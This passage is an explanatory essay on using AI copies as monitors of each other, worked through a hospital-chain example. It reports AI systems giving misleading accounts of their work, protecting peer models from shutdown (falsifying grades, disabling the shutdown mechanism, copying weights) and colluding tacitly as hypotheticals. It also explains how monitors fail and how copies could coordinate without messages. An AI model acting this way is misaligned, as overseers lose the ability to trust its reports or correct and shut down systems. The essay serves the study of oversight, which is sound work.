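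Even correlations between pairs of monitors can lead an operator to underestimate how often all of them fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of cases, and every pair misses the same case 2% of the time. If the pairs all share the same misses, the three monitors fail together 2% of the time. If each pair shares different misses, all three never fail together. The pairwise figures are the same either way, so an operator who needs only one monitor to raise the alarm also needs to know how often all three miss the same case.

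Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, and the 95% interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. No voting method can solve the problems that every model fails, because a vote can only choose among the answers that its members give.

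#### What identical weights add

None of these studies tested a panel of identical copies. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that two closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Two copies with the same weights, notes and input would probably be at least that similar, apart from the deliberate randomness in how models choose their words.

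That randomness helps with some mistakes. If copy B misses a suspicious order because of an unlucky choice early in its reasoning, a second copy may well notice it. If B misses the order because nothing in its training suggests that such orders are suspicious, another copy will miss it too. B's overall miss rate could be 5% in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the operator can give the same known bad order to ten fresh copies. If only one of them misses it, more copies are useful, but if all ten miss it, they share a blind spot.

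Four years of different work should make A and B less alike, which helps each catch what the other misses but also gives each more time to drift. Two inspectors reset to the same stored state every week rarely drift, but they are almost the same monitor. If the second sees the same material as the first, it may add almost nothing, and the estimate could fall from 33,000 years to near the 1,700 years for one inspector, or below it. Models also tend to be lenient toward their own work, which could make a copy an even weaker check.

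The evidence on shared errors is more relevant to whether monitors miss the same things than to whether copies start to drift at the same time, which nobody has measured over long periods of deployment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies can also become alike in harmful ways after they have diverged. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data the teacher produced, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. In the best-known example, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher with a strong preference for owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

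Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models. A plausible explanation treats the teacher as the original model plus a small change to its weights. That change affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers, in ways too slight for a reader to notice. When a student with the same original weights learns to imitate the numbers, the easiest way is to make a similar change, which also brings the trait. A student with different original weights needs a different change to imitate the same numbers.

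Copies share a starting point by definition. Suppose the hospital chain periodically retrains B on A's supplier summaries because they are clear and accurate. If A has drifted, B might pick up the drift even if a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the summaries. Screening notes before other copies see them would then be a weaker safeguard than it seems. If the copies learned from each other, and drift in one spread to the other before the monthly check in one case out of five, both would be drifted in about 0.4% of months, or once in 21 years.

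It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concludes that this is an unstable way for behaviour to spread. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change all of a model's weights. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and was strongest when that set was neither very small nor very large. It also depended on details such as whether the student had the same standing instructions in training and in testing. This instability is reassuring, but many operators use LoRA because it is cheap.

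*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training a student on a teacher's data can strengthen traits in the student other than the one the teacher was given, sometimes by more than that trait. B could therefore pass a test for the fault found in A even though A's data had changed B in some other way.

Subliminal learning requires training. If B's weights stay fixed and it only reads A's summaries, A can still mislead it through their content, but a reviewer has some chance of noticing that. The simplest precaution is to train each copy only on data that no other copy produced. If copies in the chain have to share what A has learned, operators can keep a reference copy that has never trained on A's output and compare B with it.

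### Different designs as a remedy

Studies of language models suggest that using monitors that are not copies helps with shared faults, but that choosing a different maker does little by itself. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing an accurate monitor mattered more than choosing one from another family.

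This may understate the value of diversity for good monitors. The models in that study were wrong often enough that independent errors alone would have produced about half of the overlap. For two monitors that each miss 5% of cases, nearly all of the overlap comes from correlation. By the same formula, 2.0% of cases get past both monitors if the correlation is 0.36, and 1.5% if it is 0.26. But if the outside monitor misses 8% instead of 5%, that 1.5% rises to 1.9%. With an assumed correlation of 0.9 between two copies, about 4.5% of cases would get past both. If that is roughly right, most of the benefit comes from no longer using identical weights, and it would be worth accepting a somewhat less accurate monitor to get it.

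Knight and Leveson recommended looking for likely shared failures and changing the designs to remove them, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. The hospital chain could do some of this even with copies, for example by keeping the sales material away from one inspector. That inspector would avoid errors caused by the material, but it would still have any blind spots that come from the shared weights.

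The operator can also measure part of the shared error without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The hospital could ask its monitors separately whether an order leaves enough saline for June and whether it leaves too little. This method gives only a minimum for the shared error, because the operator can't tell two monitors that both confidently choose the wrong statement from two that are right.

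#### More designs, more chances of a flaw

Diversity has a drawback that these comparisons leave out. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) describes it in an extreme setting. The essay proposes that no probe be allowed to leave to settle another star system without a copy of a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that enforces a short list of rules. It would protect property rights and prevent anyone from creating astronomical suffering or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe. Each copy would have to be able to overpower everyone in its own system, because help from elsewhere could take millions of years to arrive.

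If all the guardians were identical, one bug could disable every one of them. Using different designs could avoid that, but more designs make it more likely that at least one guardian has a flaw and lets its star system destroy the others. Forethought describes this trade-off but gives no numbers. The better choice depends on how many guardians must fail to cause a catastrophe.

The table assumes each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. It shows the chance of catastrophe if one flawed design is enough to cause it and if every design has to be flawed, both for independent flaws and for a *b* of 10%.

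| Number of designs | One flawed design is enough, independent | One flawed design is enough, *b* = 10% | All must be flawed, independent | All must be flawed, *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | practically zero | 0.10% |

When one flaw is enough to cause a failure, a single design is safest, and a hundred independent designs would carry a 63% risk. Using several designs would probably be worse than the table suggests, because the same number of engineers would have less time to test each one. When all the designs have to fail, adding a second design greatly reduces the risk if flaws are independent, and reduces it about ninefold if a tenth of them are shared. After that, more designs make almost no difference unless the designers can reduce *b*.

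A council of ten monitors can tolerate three that lie. If each has its own design with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that four or more are flawed is about one in 500,000. If all ten are copies of one such design, that chance rises to one in 100, because the copies are either all sound or all flawed.

Diversity also looks better if a flawed guardian can ruin only its own star system. Suppose there are 100 systems and each guardian design has a 1% chance of being flawed. If all the guardians share one design, there is a 1% chance of losing every system. If each has an independent design, one system is lost on average and the chance of losing them all is negligible. The average loss is the same, but most people would prefer losing one system to a 1% chance of losing all 100.

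A possible way around the trade-off is to put the same two designs on every probe. If either guardian can stop the other from doing harm, a catastrophe requires both designs to be flawed, however many probes there are. The probability of that is 0.01% if flaws are independent and 0.11% if *b* is 10%. However, either guardian could also block something harmless. More importantly, the arrangement works only if neither guardian can overpower the other.

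AIs of different designs will often vary in capability. The blogger quevivasbien, in *"Redundant" AI alignment*, modelled a group of AIs with randomly drawn capabilities that try to shut down any member that turns against people. When capabilities were fairly similar, the modelled risk of catastrophe was no more than 15% for ten AIs and 1% for 200, with 95% confidence. When capabilities varied widely, risks above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 AIs, because the strongest could outmatch all the others together. These results depend on guesses about how well AIs cooperate and how often they go wrong, and the model assumes that capabilities are independent. Still, copies have an advantage here that studies of correlated errors do not consider, since a sound copy is about as capable as the drifted one it has to restrain.

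The hospital chain's choice depends on what a monitor is allowed to do. If a monitor can only raise an alarm, a flawed one does limited damage, and the chain benefits from at least one that is not a copy of A. If a monitor can place orders or shut down other systems on its own, each new design adds another way for something to go wrong, and the chain is better off with one thoroughly tested design.

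## Collusion between a monitor and the system it watches

A monitor can also fail on purpose. Suppose copy A starts moving some of the hospital chain's money into an account that only A controls. Copy B reviews the payments and understands what A is doing, but approves them because B wants A to have the money. Giving B better training or more time would not help.

*Collusion* occurs when a monitor knowingly lets dangerous behavior pass because that serves its own goals, or goals it shares with the monitored system. Collusion makes the last premise of the recursive redundancy argument false, namely that nothing in the system works against the check.

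### How collusion differs from honest failure

B could also approve something dangerous without colluding:

- In a shared error, both copies believe the same false thing. A buys saline from an unlicensed supplier, and B accepts the licence because training gave both copies the same wrong idea of what a valid one looks like.
- An incompetent monitor can't follow what happened. A splits one large payment into 300 small ones, and B loses track of the money.
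- A lenient monitor sees the breach but excuses it. A skips a safety check because stocks are low, and B accepts this, as it would from any other buyer.
- A deceived monitor has false information. A gives B a fake delivery record, and B approves payment for goods that never arrived.

In all four cases, B would report A if someone corrected its understanding of a licence, gave it time to trace the payments, set a stricter rule or showed it the real delivery record, whereas a colluding B already has everything it needs to report A.

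Collusion may not show in B's overall record. Suppose A commits 100 minor irregularities and two serious ones in a year, and B, its monitor, reports 95 of the minor ones and neither of the serious ones. B has caught 93% of the total, close to the 95% expected of an honest monitor that misses one case in 20. If its misses were independent, an honest monitor would overlook both serious cases in only one year in 400, on average. But the operator can notice this pattern only if it learns of the serious cases some other way.

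People disagree about how broadly to use the word "collusion". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines it as undesired cooperative behaviour, and a LessWrong post from the same year, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, defends a similar view. One reader objected that collusion means a secret agreement. The post's author replied that many people had used the word for a large group of OpenAI agents that shared a private message board, although those agents rarely tried to hide anything from humans.

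Neither definition suits monitoring well. Requiring an agreement would exclude two copies that protect each other without communicating. "Undesired cooperation" is too broad, because it would include B approving a fake delivery record in good faith. A definition based on knowledge and motive avoids both problems, but an operator can't observe a motive directly.

The LessWrong post also recommends studying agents' ability to collude separately from their inclination to do so. Agents will probably gain the ability as they become more useful, because companies train them to coordinate on coding projects too large for one agent, and they could use the same skill to collude. Their inclination is harder to predict. The agents in *Colosseum* (2026), for example, planned collusion in writing but often did not act on it.

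### Paying a supervisor to stay quiet

Economists have a standard model of collusion in organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a principal (such as a factory owner), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. Tirole published a revised version in 1986, in which the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

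In the 1986 version, the agent's job may be easy or hard. Only the agent always knows which, but the supervisor sometimes finds proof. If the job is hard, the agent is happy for the owner to see the proof. If the job is easy, the agent would rather hide it, because the owner would expect more output for the same pay. The supervisor can pretend to have found nothing, so an agent with an easy job has a reason to pay for the supervisor's silence.

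Suppose the agent gains 10 if the supervisor suppresses the report. The pair has to disguise any secret payment, perhaps as a favour, so the supervisor receives only, say, 80% of its value. The agent will pay at most 10, which is worth 8 to the supervisor, so the owner has to offer a reward of more than 8 for the report. In general, if the agent gains *G* and the supervisor receives a fraction *k* of the payment's value, the reward must exceed *kG*.

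The owner can reduce the cost by making secret payments harder. If only half of a payment's value reaches the monitor, a reward just above 5 is enough. The owner can also give the agent less to gain. If the agent gains 5 and 80% of the payment's value reaches the monitor, the reward need only exceed 4. This is one reason Tirole concluded that the threat of collusion limits the incentives an organisation can use. A large bonus for good results may motivate the agent, but it also increases what the agent will pay to hide bad ones.

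The owner pays the reward only when the supervisor produces proof. If that happens in one inspection out of 20, the reward costs the owner about 0.4 per inspection. The owner could try to recover this cost by cutting the supervisor's fixed wage, but a supervisor who dislikes risk will want compensation for an uncertain income.

#### Evidence that the supervisor can forge

The problem would be much worse if the supervisor could forge proof, because a reward of 8 would tempt it to accuse innocent agents. Tirole's 1985 version shows a different problem. A production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and can understate the number of faults, while the owner sees only that the pieces arrived.

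If the owner could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the solution would be easy. The owner would pay the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report. Secret payments ruin this arrangement, because whenever a report of faults would lower the pair's total pay, both gain if the engineer reports no faults and they split the difference. But if reports don't affect pay, the worker has no reason to be careful. The engineer's reports are therefore useless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

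Supervision becomes worthwhile again if the owner later sees something related to quality, such as the number of pieces customers return, and can base the engineer's pay on it. Similarly, if B's reports are the hospital chain's only source of information, the chain can't tell a month without problems from one in which B suppressed a report. A payment log that neither copy can edit brings the chain's situation closer to the 1986 version, because B can ignore an entry but can't change it.

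#### Favours instead of money

Secret payments are usually favours. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get reliable information from foremen about their workshops, because they mostly sided with the employees.

Two copies that monitor each other can easily make this kind of exchange, because each can overlook the other's faults. B could ignore A's payments if A ignores B's odd staff rotas, without either paying the other. A reviewer with no other duties has less to gain from such a deal, since it has no other work whose faults A could overlook. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to enforce, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts.

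A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to look for evidence, so that it has none to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. B could do much the same by never opening the accounts where it suspects A has put the money, and then truthfully report that it saw nothing wrong. An operator therefore needs a record of what B inspected as well as what it reported.

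#### When the monitor wants the outcome itself

The supervisor in Tirole's model cares only about income. If monitor B also wants what A is trying to bring about, A doesn't have to pay it to collude. The operator then has no secret payment to block or detect, and making payments less efficient has no effect.

A reward might still work, but it would have to outweigh B's interest in the plan. Suppose the plan's success is worth 1,000 to B, on the same scale as the reward of 8. B will take the reward if it thinks its silence would raise the chance of success by half a percentage point, because silence is then worth only 5. If it thinks the increase would be five points, silence is worth 50 and B will refuse. The operator doesn't know how much B values the plan or how likely B thinks it is to succeed. B will probably think success more likely as the copies gain more control over the hospitals.

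### How copies could coordinate without messages

A drifted copy that proposed a deal to its partner would risk being reported. Separating the copies, or recording everything they write to each other, seems to make collusion harder still. But two systems may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages if each can predict what the other will do.

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a small example to show that agents can coordinate in many ways. Each day, two agents can each try to steal a cookie worth 1. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Each therefore seems certain to stop the other, and no cookies should disappear.

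Christiano then shows how that conclusion can fail. If both agents can bind themselves to interfere only with a partner that interferes with them, they will both steal every day. If they can't make commitments but meet repeatedly, each can punish interference the next day. An agent that breaks the truce gains an extra 1 today and loses 1 on each later day when nobody steals, so the truce is worth keeping if the agent cares enough about the future. If they meet only once, they may still be able to coordinate by talking, reading each other's reasoning or treating some observable action as a signal. If the designer prevents all of that, they may still be able to collude if each knows how the other thinks.

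#### The dilemma between twins

*Tacit coordination* is collusion without exchanging messages, which is possible when each party can predict what the other will do. Copies of an AI are well suited to it because one copy can predict another's behavior by working out what it would do in the other's place.

The usual way to analyse this is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the members of a group who rationally pursue their own goals can all do worse than if they had not. Suppose A and B have both drifted, and each now cares only about its own future influence. Each has seen the other do something dangerous, and they must file their reports at the same time without communicating. The operator gives more responsibility to a copy that reports its partner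 and resets a copy whose partner reports it. The table shows how good each result is for A and then for B.

| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. A and B decide at the same moment, so A's choice can't affect B's. If B stays silent, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent, so A should report whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 and the operator learns about both.

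*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the best expected outcome, treating the choice itself as evidence. A's choice is strong evidence about B's, since they are copies with the same information. Let *p* be the probability that they choose alike. A copy that stays silent can expect 3*p*, and a copy that reports can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Silence is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, silence is worth 2.7 and reporting 1.4.

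Defenders of the causal answer say that by following the evidential one, A would give up a sure gain for good news it can't bring about. Defenders of the evidential answer point out that twins who follow it get 3 each instead of 1. Philosophers have not settled the question, but the hospital chain only needs to know which way its copies reason, and it would prefer that they reason causally.

Christiano suggests that designers could influence this, since they choose how to train a system and what pressures to put on its decisions. But in a later discussion, the AI researcher Adam Jermyn thought copies were reasonably likely to collude and said nobody knew how to build a system that would treat its own copy as a stranger.

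The dilemma also assumes that each copy cares about its own influence. Suppose instead that both want the same outcome and don't mind which of them brings it about. Each then cares about the total in each cell of the table, which is 6 if both stay silent, 5 if one reports and 2 if both do. A gets a higher total by staying silent, whether B stays silent (6 rather than 5) or reports (5 rather than 2). Even a causal reasoner will therefore stay silent, so training copies to reason causally gives no protection if they share a bad goal like this.

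#### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied a version of the game in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable outcome of such a game a *program equilibrium*. In the simplest example, both players submit what *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls a CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In the table above, cooperating means staying silent. If B submits a CliqueBot, A gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither player can gain by switching, and this doesn't depend on evidential reasoning.

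CliqueBots are fragile, because one extra space in the code makes two of them defect. Barasz and colleagues proposed a more flexible program in 2014. It cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even if they are written differently, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. The programs can prove this fact about themselves, so a proof that they both cooperate must exist.

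Another approach uses simulation. A program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. If both programs do this, each simulation contains another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright. That choice passes back up the chain, so both cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only 5% of the time. With the payoffs in the table above, such an opponent would get an average of 1.2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

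Unlike these short programs, present AI systems have billions of weights, and nobody can read them and prove what a system will do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that an AI might deceive others about what code it is running. Copies avoid part of this problem, because each may know that it started from the same file as the other. But A's and B's notes now differ, so they would fail a CliqueBot's test. Even from a perfect copy of the original weights, A couldn't tell how four years of rotas had changed B.

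### When a copy has a reason to stay silent

Being able to predict a partner doesn't give a copy any reason to protect it. Suppose A has drifted and B still has the goals its makers intended. The table no longer describes B's interests, because B regards leaving A in place as a loss for the hospitals. Even if B predicts A perfectly and reasons in the same way, it will still report A because their goals differ. A's threat to report B in return would also have little effect if B cares more about the hospitals than about avoiding a reset.

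Drift also makes tacit coordination less reliable. If A has become fixated on one supplier while B has spent four years on staff rotas, A can infer less about B's inclinations from its own. In the table, selfish evidential reasoners stop protecting each other once the chance that they choose alike falls below 71%.

Two copies that have drifted in different directions could still trade favours. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would form alliances for ordinary reasons, without unusual decision theories or the ability to read each other's code. But a drifted copy would have to know that the other had drifted too. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of drifting each month, and monthly checks usually catch it, the chance that the other copy has drifted at any given time is a little over 1%, so about 99 in 100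 offers to collude would reach a copy that hadn't drifted.

Collusion thus adds little to the risk from independent drift. The earlier estimate for a monitoring pair, one undetected case in about 76 years, already assumed that a drifted copy detects nothing, so the figure is the same whether that copy misses its partner's drift or deliberately conceals it.

The danger is much greater if the AI had the bad goal before it was copied. Both copies then have the goal from the start, and each has good reason to expect that the other does too, so neither has to risk proposing collusion. B might even report A's minor faults to earn the operator's trust. A reference copy would also share the goal and could vouch for both of them.

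Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hospital chain's original system had such a goal. On the earlier figures, adding two independent inspectors that never drift cuts the risk of an undetected case over 20 years from 23% to 0.06%. If the inspectors are copies of the original, the risk stays just above 1%, however many the chain adds. A shared error also creates a minimum risk that more copies can't remove, but collusion is harder to investigate. An operator can often expose a shared blind spot by submitting an order known to be bad, but a colluding monitor has a reason to report any order it suspects is a test.

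### Whether designers can prevent collusion

Some researchers think collusion is a problem only for badly designed groups of AIs. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for this view, first in a technical report and then in a 2022 post for AI safety researchers. He wanted to use superintelligent systems to answer questions about AI safety, even if nobody could trust any one of them. The usual objection was that such systems would collude, so they could not check each other's answers.

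Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and lists six conditions that make collusion easier, along with the opposite of each. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital chain's pair.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | The hospital chain's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Two |
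| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | One honest copy can report the other |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Same weights and original goals |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Each reads the other's records |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions, little visibility | Four years of mutual inspection |
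| Everyone knows all of this | Systems lack this knowledge | Each probably knows its partner is a copy |

Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the middle column anyway. Several different systems give better answers than one. Critics are more useful if their job is to find fault, and any one of them might expose a plot. A system that starts fresh on each question can't build a relationship with its reviewers, and a system needs to know only what its task requires. In Drexler's proposed organisation, AI systems compete to write and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, specialised agents carry them out in steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

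Extra critics, like extra monitors of any kind, help only if they decide independently. Ten critics catch no more than one if the same reasoning leads all of them to stay silent.

#### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, rejected the proposal in the comments. He thought it arrogant to expect that people could make 20 superintelligent systems betray one another if all 20 could get a better result by cooperating. The systems might think of a strategy that their designers had missed. They wouldn't need similar goals, because each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them were likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the arrangement because they can't predict superintelligent systems well enough.

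Another commenter replied that AIs with different long-term goals are rivals, so they have no more reason to ally with each other than with people. The disagreement was about whether the AIs' interests are completely opposed. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If they defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the alliance. They would be indifferent only if each valued the other's victory at −1, which would make the coin toss worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Yudkowsky accepted that exactly opposed goals might give one AI a reason to betray the other, but doubted that anyone could build AIs with such goals using current methods.

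That calculation leaves out what an informer might gain. Another commenter pointed out that people would stop using any system they caught lying. One honest system could therefore expose the other 19 and remain in use itself, which gives each system a reason to confess first. The strength of that reason depends on what people can offer. If the 20 systems would share the gains equally and have a 50% chance of success, silence is worth 2.5% of the total gains to each system. A reward would have to be enormous to exceed that, and the informer would have to trust people to deliver it.

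*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point with an analogy. A few children nominally govern a city of sociopaths and keep control by rewarding informers from a treasure chest. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The page argues that the pressure to collude would be greatest just before people built an aligned superintelligence, because building it would end the other AIs' last chance at power. It also argues that every added AI brings new ways to fail, because a monitor has to be smart enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches but not so smart that it might betray people itself.

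The analogy is persuasive for systems that already want power and could take it, but it assumes that every resident is a sociopath. A single honest resident who understood the plot could warn the children. The intelligence requirement is also less of a problem for copies than for other monitors, because B is about as capable as A, which is an advantage if B's goals are sound.

Yudkowsky also objected to what monitoring would teach the monitors. A system that looks for deception has to think about other minds and how they deceive. He would prefer a single AI that works on one engineering problem and never thinks about minds, with an alarm that stops the project if it starts to. The hospital chain can't use that option, because a system that negotiates with suppliers and schedules nurses has to think about people.

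#### One arrangement that works

Drexler answered that critics had misunderstood the claim. They had said that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, and one arrangement in which they don't is enough to refute that, even if other arrangements would fail. In the discussion, which *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* collects in part, Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about intelligent entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way, and wrote that some possible set of 20 superintelligences surely contains a traitor, but the question is which sets people can build with current training methods.

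Drexler's logic is sound, but it shows only that some arrangements work. An operator has to know that its own is one of them, and a failure might not be visible until too late. Jermyn similarly objected that people choosing between approaches need to know which are likely to succeed. Jermyn also questioned some of Drexler's conditions, since companies run models over the internet, where communication is hard to restrict, and language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Vladimir Nesov added that people had often tried to get good results from groups of diverse, flawed systems, often without success.

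Drexler largely accepted that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and may give answers that support each other when the questions differ, so for some purposes designers should treat them as a single source of information. He thought some constraints would still help. Designers can block messages that carry new information, keep copies from sharing a clock so that they can't time a joint action, and rerun a copy many times from a saved state to see when it lies.

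Christiano's 2015 essay *On heterogeneous objectives* argues that common training methods don't reward collusion. The usual method makes small changes to a system and keeps those that improve its score on the training cases. If a monitor lets a theft pass, a slightly different version that stopped the theft would have scored better, so training pushes the monitor towards stopping it. A favour that the thief might return later doesn't count, because the method compares the two versions on the same cases. The essay makes an exception for agents with long-term goals of their own, and says that a group of such agents should be expected to pursue only some mixture of what they want. It also acknowledges that training might produce such agents by accident.

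Drexler's argument is meant to hold even for systems that would deceive people if they could, so his dispute with Yudkowsky is not only about long-term goals. They mainly disagree about whether such systems could count on each other not to expose a plot. Yudkowsky assumes that sufficiently intelligent systems can predict each other well enough to do so, even if designers make them different and keep them apart. Drexler assumes that a system surrounded by unfamiliar critics, some of them built to oppose it, would correctly conclude that a plot was too risky. Nobody has tested either assumption on superintelligent systems. Drexler's seems more plausible for systems that answer one question at a time than for agents that work beside each other for years.

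Copies that share a bad goal can predict each other without superintelligence, because each can consider what it would do itself. Drexler and Yudkowsky have similar views on this point. Drexler would count A and B as one source, and Yudkowsky would expect them to cooperate. The two men would disagree about whether the hospital chain could solve the problem by adding monitors of other designs.

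## What has been observed when AI systems watch or work beside one another

Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about superintelligent systems, but companies already have AI systems review each other's work and run them in large groups. Experiments and incidents from 2026 give some idea of how often present systems excuse, protect or copy one another. Few involved a monitor that had to catch a dangerous copy, so some are much more relevant to the hospital chain than others.

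### Leniency towards a model's own work

Language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this preference comes partly from familiarity, since models score text higher when it is more predictable to them, and that it extends to text from similar models. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected mistakes from an outside source but left identical mistakes in their own output. Some of this preference may be harmless, because a strong model may favour its own answers when they are better. Khullar and colleagues therefore kept the work the same and changed only how they presented it.

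The researchers tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. In one test, a model wrote a patch (a change to an existing program) and rated its correctness. It gave the rating in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a fresh conversation where a user presented the patch. The program's own tests showed which patches worked. In fresh conversations, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time, compared with 92% after a follow-up question and 89% in the same response. Wrong rankings were therefore about eleven times as common in the same response as in a fresh conversation.

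Ratings rose most for broken patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files if they rated it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

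Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared mainly when the review continued the conversation in which the model had done the work. This is encouraging for a monitoring pair, because B normally reads A's orders in a separate conversation, as the fresh reviewer did, even though both copies have the same weights. The chain would lose that advantage if it saved computing time by adding a review question to the end of A's session.

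Testing a reviewer in the chain on stock examples could also make it look more reliable than it is. Models that rated another model's code in the same conversational formats still ranked it correctly 99% of the time, so such a test would not have revealed the problem.

Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple tasks, not sessions with many steps. Their fresh reviewers also had no four-year working relationship with the system under review. Reviewing in a fresh conversation removes much of the leniency a model shows toward work it has just done, but copies with identical weights still make correlated errors.

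### Protecting other models from shutdown

Inflated ratings matter more when a low rating has consequences. *Peer-preservation* is behaviour that protects another model from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports it in all eight models the researchers tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the standard set-up. A model works for a fictional company as "Agent 1". Its stored memories describe earlier trust games with "Agent 2", a model of the same family. Agent 2 has a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Agent 1 then receives an office task that affects Agent 2. In one version, it grades 20 of Agent 2's answers, which deserve a failing grade, and a policy shuts down any agent whose average is below a threshold such as 80%. In other versions, Agent 1 can change the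 setting that enforces shutdown, or has to clear a server that holds Agent 2's weights.

Models protected their peers by introducing errors into their reports, disabling the shutdown process and copying weights to another server. The highest rate was 99%, for cooperative peers. The relationship between the models mattered. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the research, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Gemini 3 Flash tried to tamper with the shutdown mechanism almost every time for a cooperative peer, but only 15% of the time for an uncooperative one.

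Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention peer preservation. The models learned only that a peer existed and how it had behaved. Some models also inflated the scores when they believed nobody was watching, but graded accurately when they thought people were. An operator that tested such a monitor openly would get a misleadingly good result.

These findings weaken the earlier argument that a sound copy has no reason to protect a drifted one. That argument depends on B caring only about the hospitals. If B also tends to protect partners it has worked well with, it might cover for A without having any bad goal of its own. After four years of smooth cooperation, A and B would resemble the high-trust pairs more than the low-trust ones, and B might see a reset as much like a shutdown.

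But Agent 2 had only performed badly, not stolen money or endangered patients, and a model that inflates a colleague's grade might still report a theft. The results also don't establish that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. A model might be equally generous to a human employee who was about to lose a job, in which case the cause would be a reluctance to inflict a severe penalty. The difference would hardly matter to the hospital chain, because its monitors' reports can also lead to severe penalties.

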